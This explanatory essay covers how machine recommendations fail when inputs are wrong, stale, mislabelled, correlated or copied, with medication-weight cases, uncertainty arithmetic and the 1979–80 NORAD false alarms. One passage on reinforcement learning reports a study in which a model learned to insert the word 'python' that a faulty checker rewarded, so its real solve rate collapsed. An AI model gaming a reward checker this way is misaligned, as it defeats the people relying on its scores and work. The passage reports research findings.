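# Reliability of machine recommendations that depend on curated inputs and subsidiary systems

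## What a machine recommendation rests on

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options for a person who decides. Doctors use such systems to choose drugs and doses, military staffs to select targets, pilots to avoid collisions, and officials to judge benefit claims. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, software supports a decision when it gives a clinician information and options to weigh alongside whatever else the clinician knows about the patient. A ranked list of treatments qualifies, but a directive that replaces the clinician's judgement does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) makes a finer distinction, separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution.

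The person making the decision often sees only the recommendation, which depends on a chain of six parts. Any one of them can be faulty while the others work as designed.

| Part | What it is | In a program that doses drugs by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Source or sensor | The person or instrument that produces the first observation | A scale, or a relative who states the patient's weight |
| Stored record | The entry that keeps the observation for later use | The weight field in the medical record |
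| Subsidiary system | A sensor, database, program or AI agent whose output the decision-support system takes as input | The pharmacy's own database |
| Human curation | The work of selecting, labelling, weighting, correcting or updating the data | A nurse who replaces an old weight with a new one |
| Calculation | The rule or model that turns inputs into an option | Dose per kilogram times weight |
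| Presentation | The form in which the result reaches the person who decides | A line on the prescriber's screen |

The parts overlap a little. A scale that sends its readings directly to the dosing program is both a sensor and a subsidiary system, and curation can happen anywhere in the chain.

### One wrong dose

If a drug's dose is 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, a patient who weighs 150 pounds, or 68 kg, should get 2 × 68 = 136 mg. But if someone reads 150 off the scale and types it into a field that the program treats as kilograms, the program will recommend 2 × 150 = 300 mg, about 2.2 times the right dose. An engineer who checked the code, the dose table and the multiplication would find nothing to fix, because the error was in the recorded weight.

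*Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) reviewed 1,291 reports of these errors filed by Pennsylvania healthcare facilities over seven years. In 300 of them, staff had confused pounds with kilograms. Of all 1,291 errors, 966 reached the patient and 11 caused harm. The counts include only errors that people noticed and reported, so they don't give a rate per patient.

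In one of the reports, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kg for a patient who needed alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The pharmacy prepared 90 mg, but the correct total was about 65 mg. Nurses verified the dose against the same wrong weight. The patient had received about 81 mg by the time someone noticed the error, then bled into the chest and needed a breathing tube. An independent check uses evidence other than what the recommendation was based on. Here, that would have meant weighing the patient again or looking at the patient.

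In other reports in the collection, the fault lay elsewhere in the chain. In one, a failure of curation, a nurse mistakenly changed a premature infant's weight from 0.58 kg to 6 kg. The nurse corrected it within the same minute, but the pharmacy had already picked up the wrong figure and dispensed roughly ten times the intended potassium. The infant's heart slowed, and staff had to resuscitate. In another hospital, the pharmacy's system held 82 kg for a patient who weighed 68 kg, because new weights in the medical record were not passed on to it. In a third, the chart gave a patient's weight as 63 kg and marked it "estimated". An order for heparin, which prevents clotting, pulled in the number automatically, and the mark evidently had no effect on the order. This is a loss of provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of data, when, and what anyone changed.

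### Fitness for use

Researchers mostly define data quality as fitness for use. Darapaneni and colleagues trace the idea to a 1996 study by Richard Wang and Diane Strong, who asked people who use data what they wanted from it and arrived at fifteen dimensions in four groups, with accuracy as only one of the fifteen. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026) adds a distinction between generic requirements, which hold for any use of the data (a date field should contain dates), and specific ones, which depend on the task. Timeliness is specific, since a week-old weight is good enough for most adults at a routine visit but may be useless for a newborn.

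In one case from the Pennsylvania reports, staff calculated a dose from an accurate weight that was the wrong one to use. A patient's kidneys failed after she received acyclovir, an antiviral drug, at a dose based on her actual body weight. According to the hospital's infectious disease team, staff should have used her ideal body weight, which leaves out much of the excess in an obese patient. *A Quality Initiative to Improve Appropriate Medication Dosing in Pediatric Patients* reports that prescribers at one hospital used an appropriate weight in 37% of the orders studied for children with obesity. The hospital then changed its record system to help prescribers choose a different dosing weight, rather than to make weight measurements more accurate, and the share rose above 74%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the later patients were slightly older, but age is unlikely to explain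 such a large increase.

Nobody can certify a database as good for every decision. An organisation's reference database, which it treats as the official record for a kind of decision, may serve one decision well and be a poor basis for the next.

### Wrong, missing, stale and mislabelled

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between a real-world thing and its representation in a database. It lists 35 types of error and warning sign. Four broad kinds are enough for tracing a recommendation back through its chain.

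A simple rule will reject some data that do not match reality, such as a salary of −54,000, because the value is impossible. But a salary recorded as 10,000 when the true figure is 54,000 breaks no rule. The catalog calls such data valid but incorrect.

Data are missing when a real value exists but has not been recorded. A blank field shows that the value is missing. Disguised missing values are more troublesome because software treats them as real data. For example, someone may enter the tax number 12 345 678 901 because the employee has not yet supplied one and the form does not accept an empty field.

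A stale record was true when someone made it but has since become false. In Bhadauria and colleagues' notation, the stored value equals the true state at an earlier time τ′ but not at the present time τ. Unlike other faults, staleness can arise without anyone changing the record. An employee moves house, a patient loses weight, or a building changes its use (the issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran), and the entry is no longer correct.

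Mislabelled data are accurate values recorded under the wrong unit, field, person or category. The 150 in the dosing example was mislabelled, since the scale did read 150. In a Pennsylvania case, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field, and heparin ran at 72 units per kilogram per hour instead of 12. In machine learning, a "label" is the answer that a person attaches to a training example. A wrong label does the same kind of damage, but it may affect every later case instead of just one.

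The boundaries between these kinds are loose, and 150 kg could equally be called a wrong value. The distinction is useful because each kind needs a different repair. Converting the units corrects a mislabelled weight, but a misread weight has to be measured again.

Errors in inputs can also be either random or systematic. Random error scatters values in both directions around the truth, so the average of many measurements tends to be close to it. Systematic error pushes many inputs the same way, and averaging does not remove it. As an example of random error, or noise, Bhadauria and colleagues describe electronic time clocks whose small timing faults make recorded pay vary by some tens of dollars from one payroll run to the next. Systematic error occurs when, for example, managers in several departments fail to record the training certificates of contract staff. The database will then understate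 that group's qualifications however many entries it holds.

A systematic error can be reassuring because repeated measurements agree. In one emergency department, a nurse weighed a patient twice on a bathroom-style scale, got 62 kg both times and set the heparin dose accordingly. When the patient reached the ward, a bed scale gave 72.2 kg. The nurse then weighed herself on the first scale and found it off by 10 kg. Weighing the patient twice was a sensible way to catch a one-off error, but it could not reveal a faulty scale, and the second reading made the wrong weight look confirmed. The bed scale and the nurse's own known weight exposed the fault because neither depended on the first scale.

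### What a tested accuracy covers

Makers of decision-support systems usually report how often the system was right in a test. Suppose testers weigh 1,000 patients on a calibrated scale, double-check every entry, and find that a dosing program gives the right dose for 990. The 99% is a conditional probability, the chance of a right dose given inputs like those in the test. Suppose the program is then used on a ward where 5% of the weights are entered in pounds in a field meant for kilograms. If it gives the right dose to 99% of the other patients and to none of those with bad entries, its accuracy on the ward is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The numbers are invented, but in general a correct test result doesn't describe how accurate the same program is when its inputs are worse.

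Testers can also miss the problem entirely if they take their answer key from the same records as the inputs. A tester who calculates the "right" dose from a recorded weight of 150 kg will get 300 mg and mark the program correct.

The gap can also occur when the data are accurate. A dosing rule that performs well in children of ordinary build has no tested accuracy for children with obesity, even if they are weighed correctly. The FDA guidance asks manufacturers to describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients, and to disclose any groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. It also asks them to state which inputs the software requires, how to obtain them and what quality they must have. This seems the right information to ask for, but clinicians must still work out how their ward's data differ from the test data, and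 they cannot do that if they don't know that the ward's scale is faulty.

### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The idea that wrong inputs produce wrong outputs is usually summed up as "garbage in, garbage out", a slogan from early computing, but the idea is older. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, recalled in his memoirs that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him: "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" He wrote that he could not understand what confusion of ideas would provoke such a question, but he then came close to answering it. His planned Analytical Engine could be built so that, after it had received its question, an operator could stop it, move the number wheels to other digits, and still find the next calculation correct. Babbage thought this property useless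 because the mechanism should be kept locked under glass anyway. It would also have protected only the calculation, not the figures entered at the start.

The earliest printed use of the phrase cited in Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) is from an Indiana newspaper article of 10 November 1957 about the US Army's computer programmers. One of them, William Mellin, explained it as a matter of sloppy programming. By July 1961 the blame had moved to operators. *GIGO (1961)*, a mailing-list post on the phrase's history, quotes Vice-Admiral John Hayward, deputy chief of naval operations, as saying that month that a military computer system was "only as good as the men who operate it". That December a reader complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that data processing people had coined "Gigo" "to defend their position", and argued that a proper system should have controls at input,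 processing and output. His complaint was reasonable, because a slogan that blames bad results on inputs can easily become an excuse for software that accepts anything.

Books often credit the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces that claim to an anonymous Wikipedia edit of 2007. Another editor marked it as needing a citation, a printed book repeated it three years later, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited the book. Fuechsel had written in 2004 that he believed he had coined the phrase in 1958 or 1959, and had asked whether he was right. The 1957 article is earlier than that, and no one knows who coined the phrase.

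Bad inputs often yield plausible outputs, although the slogan's "garbage out" suggests a result that anyone would recognise as rubbish. A dose of 300 mg is correct for a patient of 150 kg, and some patients do weigh that much. In the alteplase case, the right dose is about 0.9 mg per kilogram, which would have come to 144 mg for 160 kg. The pharmacy prepared 90 mg, apparently because a maximum dose capped the total. The cap limited the overdose, but it also made the dose look normal, since 90 mg is the right amount for a patient of 100 kg.

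Tighter limits on what the software accepts are of limited help. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, which describes ordering software at a children's hospital, warns of "a culture that thinks in pounds but doses in kilograms". The hospital wanted alerts for weights that were too high or too low. But many of its patients were extremely light because of illness, and a growing number had obesity, so a strict alert would have gone off constantly for correct weights.

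Mix-ups between pounds and kilograms are among the easier errors to spot, because they are large and the patient is in the room. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory noted in 2018 that clinicians who know the patient often catch them, though it called reliance on vigilance insufficient. Smaller errors are harder to notice. Of the 47 wrong weight estimates that Bailey and colleagues could compare with a measured figure, 38 were off by more than 10%. The patient whose estimated 63 kg went into the heparin order actually weighed 58 kg. That error, about 9%, was found only after blood tests had shown too strong an effect on two consecutive days.

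## How errors in the inputs reach the recommendation

A 9% error in a patient's weight makes a weight-based dose wrong by 9%, because the program only multiplies. Most decision-support systems also combine inputs, average some of them, pass results from step to step and compare the outcome with a cut-off. Each of these operations can shrink, enlarge or hide an error.

### Several uncertain inputs

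Suppose a system calculates a result y from N inputs, so that y = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_N). If the errors are small, the variance of the result is approximately

u²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y, f | The result, such as a dose or a risk score, and the rule that produces it |
| xᵢ | The estimate used for input number i |
| u(xᵢ) | The standard uncertainty of that input, meaning the estimated standard deviation of its error |
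| cᵢ | The sensitivity coefficient ∂f/∂xᵢ: how much y changes per unit change in xᵢ while the other inputs stay fixed |
| u(xᵢ, xⱼ) | The covariance of two inputs' errors, equal to r · u(xᵢ) · u(xⱼ), where the correlation r runs from −1 to +1 |
| Σᵢ<ⱼ | A sum over every pair of inputs, counting each pair once |
| u(y) | The standard uncertainty of the result, the square root of the whole expression |

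The international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) gives a formula for how uncertainty in the inputs carries through to the result, which it calls the law of propagation of uncertainty. The US standards institute, NIST, gives the same formula in *Law of Propagation of Uncertainty*.

When the rule is a multiplication, the formula applies to percentage uncertainties. If an infusion depends on a weight uncertain by 3% and a drug concentration uncertain by 4%, and the errors are unrelated, the result is uncertain by √(3² + 4²) = 5%. This is less than 3 + 4 = 7% because unrelated errors sometimes cancel. If the errors have a correlation of +1, they never cancel, and the covariance term raises the total to 7%.

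Leaving out the covariance term can understate the uncertainty, as an example from JCGM shows. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Treating the ten errors as unrelated gives an uncertainty of √10 × 0.1 = 0.32 ohm for the total. But if the standard is off, all ten resistors are off by the same amount in the same direction, so the correct figure is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm.

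Shared errors can also be harmless, depending on how the system uses the inputs. When the rule subtracts one input from another, one coefficient is negative, so the covariance term is negative and the shared errors offset each other. The emergency department scale that read 10 kg too low was useless for setting a heparin dose, but it could still have measured how much weight a patient lost in a week.

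The formula covers only the uncertainty that someone has estimated. JCGM warns that uncertainty figures are not meant to account for mistakes in recording or analysing data. For example, entering a weight in pounds as kilograms makes it 2.2 times too large, and u(x) will not include that error.

### Why more sources may not help

Averaging many sources is the usual remedy for noisy data, and the propagation formula shows how far it works. Take n sources, each with error variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The rule is an average, so every coefficient is 1/n. The variance terms add up to n × s²/n² = s²/n. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each adds 2·r·s²/n². Together:

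variance of the mean = s²/n + r·s²·(n−1)/n

As n grows, s²/n falls towards zero, but the other term rises towards r·s². With s = 10, r = 0.3 and 100 sources, the variance is 1 + 29.7 = 30.7, and the standard error (its square root) is about 5.5. With 100 independent sources, it would be 1. Ten correlated sources already give 6.1, and a million give 5.48, so sources beyond the first ten reduce the error very little. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves the same result for yes-or-no answers from AI agents: if the correlation stays above zero, the variance does not shrink towards zero, however many agents vote.

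The effective number of independent sources is n/(1 + (n−1)r), which approaches 1/r as n grows. For the 100 sources above, both values are about 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven model families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. Checked against the majority view of 100 human annotators, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding similar models could not have raised that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%.

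Correlated sources can still be worth combining. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 independent votes but did better than every single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out that the effective number of votes also doesn't show how accurate a majority will be. In one of its tests, three leading models worth 1.4 independent judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven, worth 3.8, reached 91.5%, so a few accurate sources can beat a more varied group. Correlation does make the number of sources misleading, along with any margin of error calculated from it.

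### A bias that every source shares

A constant bias doesn't appear in a standard error. If every source is off by b on average, the expected squared error of the mean is b² plus the variance of the mean, and more data shrink only the variance.

In early 2021 a survey of US adults on Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared it with official vaccination counts and found that by mid-May it overstated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 dose by 17 percentage points. A poll of about 1,000 people, drawn from a panel recruited by post, was off by 4 points. The researchers calculated that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. A rough check supports this, since a random sample of nine from a population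 that is half vaccinated has a standard error of √(0.25/9), or 17 points.

The bias behind such an error can be very slight. Bradley and colleagues use an exact identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of responses and σ the standard deviation of the answers across the population. ρ is the correlation between what a person's answer is and whether the survey records it. With about 255 million adults, 250,000 responses and σ near 0.5, a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 points. Someone looking through the responses would be unlikely to notice a correlation that small. The error arose partly because the survey underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, by nearly 20 points. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) made a similar comparison for India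 and found that about 25,000 weekly responses were equivalent to a random sample of 2, while a designed survey roughly a tenth as large was equivalent to a random sample of 9.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the US survey's designers, argues that no one number describes a survey's suitability for every purpose. For deciding which areas should get resources, it puts the survey's effective size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This is right in principle, since a bias that is the same everywhere cancels in a comparison, as the faulty scale's did, but the survey's bias varied from state to state. In March its ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, although this rose to 0.78 by May.

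### Long chains and old records

Many recommendations depend on a series of steps that must all go right. If there are 20 steps, each 99% reliable and failing independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each step could fail at most about once in 2,000 times.

Whether the steps fail independently matters less for a chain than for an average. However the failures are related, the chain's reliability lies between 80%, if no two steps ever fail on the same case, and 99%, if all the failures fall on the same cases. Correlation makes an average less reliable but helps a chain, because more of the failures fall on the same cases. The calculation also assumes that no step corrects an error made in the one before. A nurse who reweighs the patient, or backup equipment, can make the chain more reliable than its steps.

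Age affects a record in much the same way, because each year is another step at which the record can become wrong. If 1% of sites change use each year (a rate chosen for illustration), the share of seven-year-old records that are still correct is 0.99⁷ = 0.932. About 68 in every 1,000 are then wrong, even though all were entered correctly. If staff had updated the records steadily, so that their ages were spread evenly between zero and seven years, about 34 would be wrong.

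Errors from stale records tend to be systematic. On a list of military sites, the stale entries are all places that are no longer military, and no entry has the opposite error to offset them. Copying the list into a second database copies these errors too, so the second database doesn't provide an independent check.

Engineers have a routine way of allowing for age. In another of JCGM's examples, the maker of a voltmeter states how accurate it is between one and two years after calibration. Someone using it at 20 months combines the resulting 8.7 microvolts of uncertainty with the 12 microvolts from scatter in the readings, for a total of √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts. Taking more readings reduces only the uncertainty from scatter. A date flag on an old record serves a similar purpose but doesn't quantify the doubt.

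### Copied reports

Suppose 1% of 10,000 sites are targets an analyst is looking for. A source reports 95% of the targets but also wrongly reports 5% of the other sites. It will report 95 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other sites, so a site with one report has a 16% chance (95/590) of being a target.

A second, independent source with the same error rates would also report about 90 of those 95 real sites, but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms. Two reports therefore raise the probability that a site is real to 78%. If the second source copied the first, it would repeat all 95 real sites and all 495 false alarms, and the probability would stay at 16%. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and it was among the faults of RYAN, a Soviet programme of the 1980s to detect preparations for a nuclear attack.

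Often the analyst can't tell whether a report is a copy. If there is a 50% chance that it is, the same arithmetic gives a probability of 26%. Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the probability from 78% to 56%. A copy repeats every false alarm, whereas an independent source repeats only one in twenty, so even a few copies greatly increase the share of false alarms among sites reported twice. Finding out where the second report came from may be more useful than getting a third.

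The calculation requires that observers' errors be unrelated once the truth is fixed. Two observers whom the same decoy would fool don't meet this requirement, even if neither copies the other. Kohli's nine judges answered separately, but when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

### Near the cut-off

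Systems often calculate a number, compare it with a cut-off, and recommend one thing below it and another above. For example, a program might recommend a lower dose for patients under 60 kg, using a scale whose random errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg. If a patient weighs 80 kg, an error would have to exceed 20 kg to change the recommendation. If a patient weighs 64 kg, the scale will read below 60 kg about 2% of the time, and the program will recommend the wrong dose. At 61 kg, this will happen about 31% of the time.

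The propagation formula fails here because it relies on slopes, and a recommendation that jumps at 60 kg has a slope of zero everywhere else. For the 61 kg patient, the formula would give the recommendation zero uncertainty. It is more useful to compare the uncertainty in the patient's weight with its distance from the cut-off. An average over all patients can also be misleading. A test may correctly find that small weighing errors rarely change the advice, even though they could change it for someone who weighs 61 kg.

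A wrong assumption about the data can have the same effect as a wrong value. Hossain and colleagues had five language models, each prompted in two ways, choose between a better and a worse answer in each of 100 pairs, which gave 1,000 votes. By a common convention, a difference counts as real when the test statistic z exceeds 1.96. Treating the votes as independent gives z = 2.03, which is above that threshold, but treating each pair as one observation gives 1.52 for the same votes, which is below it. The conclusion changed in this way in up to 28% of the samples they drew, depending on the type of question.

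A small error that reverses a recommendation near a well-chosen cut-off does little harm on average, because the two options are about equally good there. The harm can be much greater when the cut-off marks a real change in the outcome. Bradley and colleagues note that in a state near herd immunity, which they put at 70–80% vaccinated, an error of 10 points could separate containment from uncontrolled spread. Large errors can also do serious harm. Counting a copied report as independent moves a site from 16% to 78%, past any cut-off in between. Entering pounds as kilograms records a 50 kg patient as 110 kg. The resulting advice may be badly wrong, yet the case looks clear because the recorded number is now far from the cut-off.

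### Wrong values that are also valid

Software can reject an impossible value, and it can query an unlikely one. Benetti, Palma and Sanchez Varretti (2026), in *A Categorical Error Sensitivity Index (ISEC)*, study errors that pass both tests because the wrong entry is a legitimate category. They call an error irrecoverable when four conditions hold:

- the entry is a valid category;
- it breaks no rule of the database;
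- nobody notices it when the data are totalled;
- nothing remains from which to reconstruct the intended label.

One dataset holds 1,069,280 records from legal-aid centres in Argentina, where staff wrote "caba" for the city of Buenos Aires and "cba" for the province of Córdoba. A clerk who leaves the first "a" out of "caba" places the person in Córdoba, and the entry still looks valid. More than 56,000 records use these or similar abbreviations ("pba", "gba", "ba"). In a test catalogue of metal-cutting tools, swapping two neighbouring letters turns AAGX110216 into AGAX110216, a valid code for a different part.

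A typing error that produces "xba" is a lesser problem than one that produces "cba". No place called "xba" exists, so the software can detect the error and prompt the clerk to correct it, although it cannot tell whether the clerk meant "cba", "pba" or "gba". A mistaken "cba" matches a real place, so the entry gives the software no reason to prompt the clerk.

The index scores each pair of categories by how easily people could confuse them:

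ISEC = (1 + F) / (D^α × C^(1−α))

F is the base-10 logarithm of the two categories' average frequency, D is how far apart they are in meaning, and C is the total weight of the typing mistakes needed to turn one into the other. An organisation can give a lower weight to likely slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key. α sets the balance between meaning and spelling. Common categories that resemble each other get the highest scores, and the researchers suggest asking users to confirm those entries.

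The scores rank risks and are not error rates. The 56,000 records are those at risk of confusion, and an unknown number of them are wrong. Nobody can find that number by analysing the database, because the wrong entries look exactly like the right ones. Someone would have to check the original forms or ask the people concerned.

Such errors can also survive when an agency adds up its records, even if they are random. Suppose 40,000 people belong under "caba" and 10,000 under "cba", and clerks mistype 1% of each as the other. Córdoba then gains 400 records and loses 100, so its total is 10,300, which is 3% too high. In general, random confusion between a large category and a small one inflates the small one. Next year's data will show the same excess, which will make it look real. Benetti and colleagues use the term "structured misinformation" for figures that are consistent with each other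 but wrong.

### Whether large models average errors away

There is good evidence that random errors matter less for modern AI models, which learn from so many examples that individual mistakes largely cancel out. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used 2,818 labelled examples to train a small model to sort messages, for instance by the department that should handle them. They then retrained it with some labels deliberately wrong.

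| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, always the same likely mix-up | 79.4% | −7.4 |

Random errors in a tenth of the labels did no measurable harm. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered performance by 3.4 points with the full dataset and by 5.6 points with half of it. But when each wrong label was the option most easily confused with the right one, the same number of errors did more than twice as much harm, because the wrong labels were consistent enough for the model to learn them. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run on artificial data, and the method may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of error. The first answers to change were those in which the original model had the least confidence, much as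 with the patients near 60 kg.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and an automatic checker rewards the answers it accepts, shows a larger contrast. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 5% to 72% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A simple theory explains this result. If the checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. With 40% reversals that factor is 0.2, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. The theory doesn't explain every result, since another model collapsed with 30% reversals, where the factor is 0.4.

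Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse than errors it can't. In one experiment, when the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of problems the model solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. More training only gave the model more practice at producing the word. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

Another way to average is to ask for several answers and take the most common. Doing this with one model raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. Asking different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one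 set of multiple-choice questions, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling, probably because the training data of the other 14 ended too early.

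An error in the case at hand differs from an error in the training data or in the model's interpretation of a question, because there is only one patient and one weight field, so there is nothing to average. A good model may still detect that 150 kg is hard to reconcile with the patient's recorded height, and a street address in Buenos Aires could show that "cba" should read "caba". If the record contains nothing to check the entry against, a larger model will do no better than a small one.

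## Sensors and subsidiary computers that fail

A nurse who doubts a weight in a patient's record can weigh the patient again. Missile-warning centres and aircraft take most of their inputs from other machines, and the people in charge may have only minutes or seconds to find out that one of those machines is wrong. A fault in a component typically becomes a wrong action in four steps:

1. The component sends a false value in its normal format. Some broken sensors go dead, which is easy to notice, but many keep sending numbers.
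2. The main system checks the form of the value, and perhaps its range, and the value passes.
3. The system calculates with the value as if it were the true quantity. Its rules make no allowance for the chance that the component has failed.
4. The result goes to a screen or a motor. Any evidence against it stays elsewhere, on another screen or in a sensor that the system does not consult.

A second sensor can stop the process at step 2, but only if the designers made the system compare the two.

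### Exercise data on live screens

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado that combined signals from satellites and radars. The computers sent the results to other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers. On 9 November 1979, the live warning display showed a simulated Soviet attack that had been written to test the computers.

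According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), which collects declassified documents, the false attack appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off without him. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. In the account of Robert Gates, later CIA director, the first call reported about 250 missiles and the second 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Another National Security Archive release gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400.

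According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, officials at SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly and noticed within 60 seconds that it contradicted the reported attack. The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The early-warning satellites were also working and had detected no launches. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that staff had settled the matter in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes.

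Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that account. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because the test software had moved into the live display in a way nobody could explain. Hartinger (1980), writing as NORAD's commander, reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. Afterwards it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. A test computer with no link to the live system cannot put false missiles on the live screens, so this fix should work whatever the exact cause was.

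### Twos among the zeros

NORAD sent the other command posts a continuous stream of filler messages to confirm that its lines to them were open. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated, locates the chip in the device that assembled the messages. The computers that analysed the sensor data were right throughout. Replacing a 0 with a 2 is the same kind of error as "cba" for "caba" in the Argentine records, because the wrong entry is also valid.

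The more serious of the June alarms came on the 3rd. The times here are from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, and are counted from the first false display.

| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
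| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles; a display of 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed, follows |
| 32 | The Pentagon ends its emergency conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's screen showed none of this, because its data arrived by another route. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff correctly answered that they had no sign of a launch, but they could not see what their own equipment was sending out.

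SAC and the Pentagon had the evidence they needed because data from the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles reached them directly as well as through NORAD, and the direct displays were empty. Air Force staff gave the senators two more reasons for the disbelief: the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were false.

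The alert measures went ahead anyway. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically triggered the launch of an airborne command post in the Pacific. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and according to the National Security Archive it stayed up for several hours.

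On 6 June the fault recurred while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find it. Software that NORAD had added to detect a repeat failed to do so, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

The chip is probably the right explanation, but some details remain unexplained. Random 2s account for 200, 220 and 2,020, but not for the 9,000 missiles that appeared for about six seconds at a command post in Maryland on 28 May, or for the 6 on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

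NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data under most conditions. These changes addressed the fault, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that false events had not stopped and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically.

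### Sunlight on clouds

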